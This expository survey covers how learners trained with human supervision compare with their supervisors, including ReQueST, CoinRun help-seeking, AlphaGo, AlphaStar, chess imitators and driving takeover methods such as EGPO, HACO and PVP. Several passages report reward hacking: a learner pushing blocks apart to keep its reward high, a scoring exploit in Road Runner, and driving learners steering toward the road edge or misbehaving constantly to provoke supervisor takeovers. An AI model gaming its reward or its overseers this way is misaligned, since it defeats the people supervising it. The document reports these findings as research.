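ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. Standard reinforcement learning fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with falls in them and trained again, the finished learner was about as safe, which suggests it did not need recordings of real accidents.

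ReQueST's learner ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner ate all three and an agent moving at random ate only one. Although their experiment does not show it, Rahtz and colleagues argue that the method could in principle exceed human performance, because the contractors explore the world and do not have to demonstrate the task well.

In another version of the world, the distance between two blocks determined the learner's reward signal, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the run, and barely did the task. Only ReQueST managed to eat apples, because a person had rated contact with the blocks as bad.

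The method needs people to recognise danger in a clip, and it works better when there are near misses to rate. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The situation is fine until the robot lets go, so the learner gets no gradual warning. The 160 hours of exploration were practical partly because anyone can walk around a virtual room, but few people could safely explore what a helicopter can do.

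### Asking for help in unfamiliar levels

All these methods rely on a person or a program to notice trouble, but a learner that has to ask for help must notice it for itself. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the learner ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner picks up a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

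During the test, the learner could ask a mentor for its next action. The mentor was another network, trained on levels with the coin in random places. In one group of methods, the learner asked when its action probabilities showed it was unsure. Over 1,000 levels, these methods did better than no help. But the learner mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin came into view, although that was the unfamiliar part of the level.

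Methods that looked for unusual images did somewhat better, but a learner that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the best of them, and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, including before the mistake.

They then trained a program directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. It beat every other method and the mentor playing alone, so with a good rule for asking, a learner and its supervisor can together outperform the supervisor. With access to the game image, the program asked at 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. A version that saw only the learner's internal representation of the image asked near ledges instead, whether or not there was a coin. The learner's network had apparently kept no record of the coin, since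 the coin's position did not matter in training. If so, no measure of the network's own uncertainty could have triggered a request in response to the coin.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested whether this was specific to one game. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 tasks, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. The learner never interacts with the expert during training. It is then tested in unfamiliar conditions, where it can hand control to the expert and take it back, but loses points for each step the expert takes. At the largest deduction per step, a learner that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero.

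Danesh and colleagues compared more than 2,600 trained policies and 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help. No method was the best on more than three of the 19 tasks, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods on several. On ten tasks, a rule trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better, so the methods were missing useful moments to ask. All the experts were programs, and the score was reward minus a penalty for using help. A learner could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail to ask before a rare catastrophe.

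## Game-playing systems that stayed at or passed human level

Games give the clearest measurements of how far a learner gets by copying people. Go and chess ratings reflect wins and losses, so researchers can place a program on the same scale as the people it copied. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. Researchers can also train the same network with and without human moves. Most of the systems below learned from recorded human games, and nobody answered queries or blocked moves while they trained, so their results are evidence about imitation rather than live supervision.

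### AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a human professional on the full-sized board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, started with behaviour cloning. They trained a network to predict the player's next move in 30 million positions from games that people had played online. In new positions, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

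They then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whether or not a person would have played the same moves. It won more than 80% of its games against the original network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, without looking ahead. The best earlier network that only imitated people had won 11% against Pachi.

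The two networks had the same structure, and the copy started with the original's weights, so the improvement came from the second stage of training. Better imitation in the first stage still helped, because small gains in predicting human moves led to large gains in playing strength. LOKI also trains by imitation first and by reward afterwards.

The complete AlphaGo program also looks ahead, using a *tree search* that plays out possible continuations before each move. The search gives each candidate move a score of

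Q + u, with u proportional to P / (1 + N),

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move leads to, P is the probability that the network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have equal evaluations, one with P = 0.4 and the other with P = 0.01. The search tries the first about 39 times before it tries the second once. After that, a good evaluation can still make the unlikely move the program's choice.

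To decide which moves to examine first, AlphaGo used the network that only imitated people, because it worked better in this role than its stronger copy, which had been improved by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. For evaluating positions, a network trained on the stronger copy's self-play games worked better, so AlphaGo used that network to judge the moves.

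### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On its 37th move in the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. The move was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

No supervisor could block AlphaGo's moves in the match, but one who enforced normal human practice might well have blocked this one. Suppose a supervisor estimates the chance of winning after each move and believes those estimates are accurate to within 5 percentage points. Under Abel and colleagues' rule, the supervisor blocks any move with an estimate more than 10 points below the highest. The supervisor correctly rates a familiar move at 56%, but rates an unfamiliar move at 45% when its true chance is 60%, and so blocks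 the better move.

The guarantee that the rule never blocks the best move holds only if the estimates are as accurate as the supervisor believes. Here, one estimate is wrong by 15 points. If the block comes with a penalty, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, the learner also gets evidence that its best move is bad.

In Go, the supervisor could find out whether an unfamiliar move was good by letting the learner play it, at the risk of losing one game. A driver supervising a car takes a greater risk by letting it finish a strange manoeuvre. Blocking everything unfamiliar may therefore be sensible on the road, even though it also blocks some improvements.

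### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's successor learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and a network with random weights. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. For every move of a game against itself, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would choose alone.
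3. The network trains to match the search's choices and to predict the winner.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero's network still learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that improves whenever the network does. It can therefore take a new step of improvement in each round, whereas AggreVaTe generally achieves only one step over a fixed supervisor.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

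To see what human data contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same structure on human moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, so a learner above a certain level can play better by agreeing with people less. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days.

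The human-trained network learned from amateur games, which limits this comparison. A network trained only on professional games might have played better. The results for predicting who would win are also less clear. In the paper's table, the self-taught network has the smaller error on professional games (0.177 against 0.207), but a sentence in the manuscript states the reverse. Training also put very little weight on predicting winners, to keep the human-trained network from memorising the results.

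A later test compared several versions of the program:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

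Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by more than 2,000 points. Its superhuman level therefore belongs to the network and the search together.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting with imitation did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, which may account for some of the difference. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's view that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise, though Master combined the two.

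AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences. It later favored variations that human players had not known.

### AlphaStar

In the video game StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. According to DeepMind (2019), an early version trained only on these games won 95% of its matches against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the gold league.

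Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered three versions of AlphaStar anonymously in StarCraft II's official online matches (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They limited how fast AlphaStar could act so that it could not win through inhuman speed.

| Training | Rating | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
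| Imitation, then 27 days of reinforcement learning | – | In the top 0.5% |
| Imitation, then 44 days of reinforcement learning | 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played | Above 99.8% |

The 84% figure compares the imitator with all ranked players, so it does not show whether the imitator was better or worse than the people it had copied. The table shows that reinforcement learning raised the imitator's rating by well over 2,000 points.

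Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar continued to need human data, because reinforcement learning alone could get stuck on a locally optimal policy. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages the change. Using aircraft well takes thousands of correct steps, and random variation will almost never produce them all.

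Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitator. In some games, they also rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. The penalty favoured human-like play, but AlphaStar also got a reward for winning and became far stronger than the imitator.

Ordinary self-play can also fail in StarCraft because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A learner that only tries to beat its latest version can then cycle through the same strategies without improving overall. AlphaStar trained in a league of almost 900 players, which included earlier versions and some players trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Even so, the anonymous matches do not measure how well a person could exploit AlphaStar after playing it many times.

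### Learning from a few demonstrations in Atari games

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) used far fewer human moves than the millions AlphaGo had to copy. A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. The learner, DQfD, first trained on recordings of this play, then played for itself and trained on both the recordings and its own experience.

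DQfD combined reinforcement learning with an imitation term. In each recorded state, the term pushed the Q-value of the person's action to at least 0.8 above that of every other action. The recordings also included the game's rewards, so DQfD could learn which of the person's actions had led to reward.

DQfD beat the best recorded human score in 14 of the 42 games and beat the worst in 29. A learner that only imitated did worse than the person in every game. In most games, it could not reproduce all the person's actions on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information missing from the learner's description of the state. Imitation therefore does not guarantee that a learner will reach expert level.

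Whether DQfD beat the best human demonstration also depended on how well the person played. The 14 games in which it did include Pong and Breakout, where the person did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the human score was easy to beat. In Pitfall and Private Eye, the person did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and DQfD scored higher than any earlier learner in the comparison but did not beat the best demonstration.

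The imitation term may have held DQfD back. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) points out that the term can make it impossible for the learner to improve on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator makes a mistake in a recorded state, the term keeps pushing the value of that mistake above the value of better actions. The results in the 14 games show that the learner can still improve on the demonstrator, perhaps because the term applies only to recorded states and the learner reaches many others.

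A higher score doesn't always mean better play. DQfD also outscored its human demonstrator in Road Runner, where reinforcement learners usually reach superhuman scores by exploiting the scoring system in a way people don't. The learner that died on purpose in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had found such an exploit.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

All the learners described so far needed a reward to surpass the people they copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that an imitator can sometimes surpass them without a reward. They trained networks called ChessFormers on the written records of online chess games. Each network learned to predict the next character of a record, without seeing a board or being told the rules.

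Three networks were trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The first two reached a rating of around 1,500, higher than any player in their training games, but the third did not pass 1,500. A player rated 1,500 would be expected to score about 95% against one rated 1,000.

These ratings come from 300 games per network against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues had worked out Stockfish's rating from its games against other programs, so the comparison with human players is indirect. Still, an error of 500 points seems unlikely.

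The improvement depends on a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move as often as people would, judging by its training data. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of all the players' scores. The ChessFormers passed their sources only at low temperatures.

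Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. The driver who took the short cut on 70% of days was a single supervisor, but the effect can be greater with several. Suppose three chess players each know one phase of the game perfectly, one the opening, one the middlegame and one the endgame. In the other two phases, each picks at random from 20 legal moves, only one of which is good. Each player finds the good move 37% of the time overall.

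In any position, one player knows the good move and the other two guess. The good move therefore appears 37% of the time in the combined data, and each of the other 19 moves about 3% of the time. A network at temperature 1 also picks the good move 37% of the time, but one that picks the most probable move always finds it. The network can do this without identifying the expert, because the expert always picks the same move and the guesses are spread over many.

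The vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the players make. If 60% of them take a pawn when doing so loses their queen two moves later, the network will take the pawn every time.

Zhang and colleagues also used a method based on the performance difference lemma to study where the improvement came from. In positions from the ChessFormer 1000's games, they compared its low-temperature moves with those it might have made at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of these blunders.

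The vote also needs varied data, because errors don't average out if everyone plays alike. Zhang and colleagues found that people's moves in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player isn't like a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. Stronger players may share gaps in their knowledge, which a vote can't fill.

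This explanation is uncertain because it is based on only three networks. The measurement of variety also leaves out most of the middle of the game, because almost every position there occurs only once in the data. Another possibility is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1,500 whatever games it learns from.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), describes three ways in which an imitator can beat its sources:

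- **Skill denoising** removes errors by choosing the most probable answer, as long as different sources' errors are not correlated.
- **Skill selection** combines specialists, provided that each mostly produces data within their own speciality.
- **Skill generalisation** combines knowledge from different experts to answer questions that need both. The training data must be varied enough that combining the knowledge is simpler for the network than memorising separate answers.

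*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* leaves out *skill discovery*, in which a learner finds an ability that none of its sources has. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond those of human experts. Majority voting favours the moves that people play most often, so it would not have produced move 37.

### Why self-play was affordable

Games have three features that made it practical for programs to learn beyond human level. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the result. A program can start again after a loss with no lasting consequences, and nothing that happens on the board can hurt anyone.

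AlphaGo Zero also had the exact rules, so it could simulate 1,600 continuations without making a single real move. A car has no such rules for what other drivers and pedestrians will do. (Self-play in simulated driving comes up in the next section.)

Every game of self-play also has a loser. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, starting with random moves. If each game were a ten-minute drive, one car would need about 93 years of non-stop driving, and even one crash per thousand drives would mean 4,900 crashes.

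## Driving and robot experiments with human takeovers

A car cannot learn through millions of failures, as a game-playing program can, so driving researchers put a supervisor at a second set of controls, usually in a simulator. The learner trains on what happens when the supervisor takes over. Unlike the labels in DAgger, the supervisor's actions during a takeover steer the car.

Most of the experiments below use MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road maps with traffic, parked vehicles, cones and warning triangles. The learner trains on one set of maps and then drives alone on maps it has not seen.

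### When the learner asks

A program can save the supervisor's attention by determining when they are needed. SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016) trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will differ too much from the supervisor's, and hands over control when the network predicts that it will. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) hands over control when the state is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail, and sets its thresholds to keep the number of requests within a set limit.

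Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that a learner's uncertainty is a poor guide to when a person would step in. In one of their examples, the car in front turns suddenly to the right and the person wants to intervene, but the learner's uncertainty stays low. Later in training, the uncertainty measure triggers a request for help on a curve the learner can already handle.

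Their method, AIM, predicts the person's decision instead:

1. For the first few runs, the person watches all the time and takes over whenever they think it necessary.
2. A network learns to score actions by how likely the person is to intervene. In states where the person drove, the person's action gets a target of −1. The learner's current action gets +1 if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount.
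3. The network also passes these scores back to earlier states, so that it can give warning before a mistake.
4. The learner then drives. If the score of its next action is above a threshold, it asks the person to take over.
5. While the person drives, the learner trains on their actions and keeps proposing its own. It takes back control when the two are close enough.
6. The network and the threshold are updated as training continues.

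As the learner gets better at matching the person, fewer of its actions get a target of +1, so it requests human help less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

AIM still needs a person to watch everything at the start, and its later requests for help depend on what the network learned from the states where the person drove. If a new danger looks nothing like those states, the learner may not request help.

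### When the person decides

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), leaves the decision to the person:

1. The learner drives while the person watches.
2. When the person sees danger, they take over and drive the car back to a safe state.
3. The program adds the states and the person's actions during the takeover to a dataset. It discards the learner's own driving.
4. The person hands back control.
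5. The policy trains on the dataset by imitation, and the process starts again.

A takeover therefore teaches the learner what to do in the states it got into, but not which of its own actions caused the trouble. The learner also learns nothing from the long stretches that the person was happy with.

When other researchers ran HG-DAgger in the MetaDrive driving simulator, its learner reached the destination in only about 4% of test runs in each of two papers. A variant called Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives more weight to the person's takeovers, reached it in 64% of runs in one paper and 47% in the other. The weighting may help because a few seconds of takeover can easily be outweighed by thousands of ordinary examples. However, both papers were presenting rival methods, and each ran these two methods only once. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HG-DAgger reached the destination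 in 47% of runs.

The person also has to choose the right moments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, work out what a good rule would be. The supervisor should take over when the learner's action would lower the expected return by more than some threshold p, assuming the supervisor drives from then on. For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the learner's final shortfall from the supervisor is at most

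pH + δεH²,

where δ is the share of steps at which the loss exceeds p, and ε is the learner's error rate on the data from the takeovers.

If p is 0, the supervisor drives all the time and δ is 1. This gives the same bound as behaviour cloning, which is 1,000 points for H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. If p is 0.01 and the learner's actions lose more than 0.01 points at 2% of steps, the bound is 10 + 20 = 30 points. A higher threshold would reduce the second term but leave more small mistakes uncorrected.

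A supervisor who corrects every small difference can therefore be a worse teacher than one who ignores the harmless ones. But the rule requires the supervisor to know the long-term consequences of each action, and Liu and colleagues consider people's decisions about when to step in too random to rely on.

### What a takeover teaches a reinforcement learner

The methods so far use takeovers as demonstrations. A takeover is also evidence that the learner's action was bad, and reinforcement learning can use both the demonstration and this evidence.

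In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) use a trained program as the supervisor. It takes over when the learner chooses an action that the program would have been very unlikely to choose. Their method, EGPO, learns from the simulator's reward at every step. When the supervisor takes over, EGPO also raises the estimated value of the supervisor's actions in those states and lowers that of the learner's.

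Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replace the program with a person at a steering wheel and drop the reward. Their method is called HACO:

1. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the person decides whether to drive instead.
2. The program stores the state, the learner's action and, during a takeover, the person's action too.
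3. A value network raises its estimate for the person's action and lowers it for the action the learner proposed.
4. The same network passes values back from each state to the one before, with a bonus for keeping the learner's actions varied.
5. A second network estimates the future cost of takeovers.
6. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value in the first network and a low cost in the second.

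A takeover shows the learner what the person prefers and that it should avoid needing the person again. When nobody takes over, it is free to try different actions. The style of supervision also matters. The learner succeeded in 83% of tests with frequent, short takeovers, but in 40% in a single comparison run with fewer, longer ones.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP; Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this by giving the person's action a value of +1 and the learner's rejected action −1. Ordinary value learning, without a reward, then spreads these values to other states. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a state ten steps before an action worth +1 gets a value of about 0.90. Without this spreading, the success rate fell from 86% to 22%.

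PVP also draws half of each training batch from the person's driving. Without this, the learner did not retain rare lessons and sometimes could not start moving at the beginning of a run, although the person had shown it how several times.

RLIF (2023) uses the least information from each takeover. It gives the learner a reward of −1 when the person intervenes and 0 otherwise, and then applies reinforcement learning. The person doesn't need to drive well, as long as they intervene at the right moments.

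In HIL-SERL (2024), a person takes over a real robot arm with a hand controller to correct it. The learner trains on these corrections and its own attempts, with a reward for completing the task. On tasks such as assembling parts, it reached nearly perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as learners that imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast. These comparisons do not directly measure whether the robot outperformed the person who corrected it. Speed is still a likely area for such a gain, since a reward for finishing sooner discourages copying a person's pauses.

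Gao and colleagues point out that with real robots, people may have to reset the equipment after an attempt, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. Taking over before the failure prevents the damage and saves people the work of resetting.

### Learners that seek takeovers

When a supervisor rescues the learner, the run often continues well, so a learning algorithm can reinforce the actions that made the rescue necessary.

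This happened in the EGPO experiments when the learner trained without the part of the method that limits takeovers. The learner drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the supervisor would take over and collect reward. Tested alone, it left the road every time and never reached its destination. HACO's learner did the same with a human supervisor when Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers.

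This happens because the value network estimates how well the learner and supervisor do together. If the supervisor always saves the car at the edge of the road and then drives perfectly for ten seconds, states near the edge will lead to good results in the data, even though the learner contributed nothing to those results.

Rewarding good demonstrations can produce the same behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for each of the person's actions during a takeover. The learner earned this reward by misbehaving all the time, so that the person never stopped driving.

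EGPO deals with the problem by setting a limit on takeovers per run. Each takeover has a price, which goes up while the learner exceeds the limit and comes down when it doesn't. HACO instead charges for the first step of each takeover, according to how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's).

Suppose an action consists of one number for steering and one for the pedals. If the learner accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the actions point in opposite directions, and the cost is 2. If both accelerate equally but the person also steers slightly right, the cost might be only 0.02.

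Li and colleagues found that a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover worked much worse than the cosine formula. In tests, the learner never moved from its starting point. They suggest this is because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the learner may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. The cosine formula barely penalizes a correction that resembles the person's.

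However, the formula measures only an action's direction, not its size. Light braking and an emergency stop have the same direction, so the cost is zero even if only the emergency stop would have prevented a crash.

### Did the learners beat their supervisors?

The table gives three scores for each driver: average return, share of runs that reached the destination, and average number of crashes per run. All the results come from simulators.

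| Method and simulator | Supervisor | Supervisor's own score | Learner's final score | Crashes during training | Supervisor's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, MetaDrive | Program | 392; 86%; 1.26 | 388; 85%; 0.56 | Total not reported | No human input |
| EGPO pilot, one MetaDrive map | Person | 220; 95%; 0.30 | 221; 90%; 0.12 | 6 | A small part of 15,000 steps; exact number not reported |
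| HACO, MetaDrive | Person | 358; 98%; 0.16 | 349; 83%; 0.79 | 30 | 8,316 of 30,000 steps |
| PVP, MetaDrive | Person | 348; 97%; 0.39 | 354; 86%; 0.90 | 77 | 14,600 of 40,000 steps |
| HG-DAgger, MetaDrive, run by the PVP researchers | Person | 348; 97%; 0.39 | 116; 5%; 1.98 | 56 | 39,000 of 51,000 steps |
| PVP, CARLA | Person | Not reported | Return and crashes not reported; 73% | Not reported | 6,600 of 24,000 steps |

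The best learners earned about the same return as their supervisors. PVP's learner scored 6 points higher than the person, but its results varied by about 24 points between repetitions, and the researchers reported results from the best version saved during each training run. The 1-point lead in the EGPO pilot is even weaker evidence that a learner outperformed its supervisor.

The learners did worse than their supervisors on the other two scores. The HACO and PVP learners reached the destination in 83% and 86% of runs, compared with 97% or 98% for the people supervising them, and crashed more than twice as often. A learner can crash more and still have a similar return because the simulator bases return on progress and speed and counts crashes separately. An unsupervised learner in the HACO paper had a return of 387, above the person's 358, but it reached the destination in only 82% of runs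 and had crashed about 2,760 times in training.

EGPO's learner did crash less often than its supervisor, 0.56 times per run against 1.26, but this improvement was not unique to learning from takeovers. A plain clone of the supervising program crashed only 0.13 times per run, although it drove at 15 km/h, about half the speed of EGPO's learner, and reached the destination in just 57% of runs. The supervising program chose its actions partly at random, so a learner may have gained by leaving out some of its random mistakes, as with the chess networks at low temperature.

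The differences between methods are less certain than the table suggests. HACO's learner succeeded in 83% of tests in its own paper but in only 14% when the PVP researchers ran it. The HACO experiment used a steering wheel and the PVP researchers used a keyboard, and a different person may have supervised. With one participant in each experiment and often one run per method, nobody can tell how much of a difference in results comes from the algorithm and how much from the person.

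### How much safer training became

Li and colleagues describe HACO's 30 training crashes as two orders of magnitude better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But HACO trained for 30,000 steps and the unsupervised learners for a million, so crashes per step give a different picture:

| Who was driving | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| HACO's learner and a person | 1.0 |
| A person alone, in the PVP experiment | 1.3 |
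| TD3, an unsupervised learner | 1.7 |
| PVP's learner and a person | 1.9 |
| SAC, another unsupervised learner | 2.8 |

PVP's learner and its supervisor together crashed slightly more often per step than TD3 did alone. The unsupervised figures are averages over a long training period, including later stages when the learner was fairly competent, so we can't tell from them how often it crashed at the beginning. Still, much of the reduction in total crashes came from finishing training sooner, because a learner that reaches a usable level in an hour with a person's help avoids the crashes it would have had over the following days of training.

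There were also 30 crashes in 50 minutes of supervised training. The count includes collisions with cones and warning triangles, so many of these crashes would have been minor on a real road. But a method that must prevent every catastrophe cannot rely on a supervisor who fails to stop this many crashes.

EGPO's safety theorem makes the same dependence explicit. It limits the risk during training to a multiple of the supervisor's own risk, and this multiple grows as the supervisor tolerates less likely actions. If the supervisor allows any action it gives a probability density of at least 0.05, the multiple is more than 21, so the theorem can guarantee a safety standard only if the supervisor is much safer than that standard requires.

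### A supervisor who drives badly

EGPO's learner did worse when its supervisor was a program that reached the destination in only 60% or 30% of runs. The weaker supervisors allowed more crashes and taught the learner less. A supervisor who takes over whenever the learner does something the supervisor wouldn't do will interrupt good actions as well as bad ones.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, tested a different rule in a method called TS2C. The supervisor takes over only if the learner's action would lower the supervisor's expected return by more than ε. In the notation of the performance difference lemma, the condition is

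V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε.

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle. The supervisor always stays behind it, which is worth 50 points. The learner tries to overtake, which the supervisor estimates is worth 55. A supervisor that compares actions takes over, so the learner never overtakes. A supervisor using the TS2C rule lets the learner overtake because the estimated return is higher. If oncoming traffic lowered that estimate to 40, the supervisor would take over.

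This is close to Abel and colleagues' rule for blocking, and it likewise requires the supervisor only to recognise bad actions.

Xue and colleagues saved a program at three stages of its training and used the three versions as good, medium and poor supervisors. TS2C's learner reached about the same level with all three, so it surpassed the weaker two. With the medium and poor supervisors, the learners in EGPO and another takeover method stayed close to their supervisor's level. When the researchers put the action-comparing rule into TS2C and left the rest unchanged, it performed much worse. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the takeover rule can limit how well the learner performs.

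The learner also needed the simulator's reward to identify when its own choices were better than the supervisor's. It could not infer from RLIF's single penalty per takeover that overtaking was worth five points more.

The supervisor's estimate can still limit the learner. In the earlier two-junction example, the driver averages 7.2 points and considers the main road worth 6, because they always turn into a slow street later. With ε = 1, the supervisor would take over whenever the learner headed for the main road, so the learner would never use the fast road that makes the trip worth 15.

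TS2C's formal guarantee is weak in practice. The return of the learner and supervisor together can fall below the supervisor's by up to ε/(1 − γ). With the settings in the MetaDrive experiments, ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, this allows a loss of 120 points, which is large because a good run earns only about 350 even before discounting. A related bound allows more crashes if the pair earns more reward. If each crash counts as a loss of 10 points, an extra 20 points of reward allows two more crashes.

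No person took part in these tests. To estimate Q, the supervising program first drove for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. At the pace of the HACO experiment, a person would need about 83 minutes to do this while a computer disturbed their steering. A person could instead judge by eye whether an action looks dangerous, but these experiments don't show that people can do this well enough to get the same result.

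### Driving without a human ceiling

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by researchers at the self-driving company Waymo, combines imitation with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The learner trained on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving. Imitation alone worked well in ordinary traffic, but adding the reward reduced failures by more than 38% in the most difficult situations, which are rare in the recordings.

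The reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce. But the comparison is again with a learner that only imitated, so it doesn't show that the car drove better than the people in the recordings.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a driving policy trained without human driving data. The policy learned by driving 1.6 billion kilometres in a fast simulator, where it also controlled the other road users. It outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded human traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

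A policy can therefore learn to drive competently in simulation without human demonstrations, just as programs learned to play Go without human games. People still had to decide what to reward and build the simulator. A policy trained this way has no supervisor whose level it could copy, but its safety on a real road depends on how well the simulated road users represent real ones.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruise control that adjusts its speed on a familiar route after the driver intervenes. In a driving simulator, 43 people who regularly used driver assistance drove the same route several times. They were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version than with the original and intervened significantly less often.

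The system assumes that people react late and too strongly, so it applies the driver's correction earlier on the route and sets the new target speed to the average of its own speed and the driver's. For example, if the driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 140 metres along a road, the algorithm extends the correction back to 80 metres. If the car was doing 50 km/h and the driver wanted 60, the new target is 55. If the driver intervenes again next time, the target moves further.

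Success here means that the driver is content, so a learner cannot score higher by driving better than the driver wants.

### What the simulators leave out

A crash in MetaDrive can't injure the supervisor. On a real road, the same person might take over much earlier, and the learner would then get less experience of difficult situations. Even in the simulator, HACO's supervisors usually slowed the car down to rescue it, and the learner became slow and hesitant at junctions. More cautious supervisors might make the learner even more hesitant.

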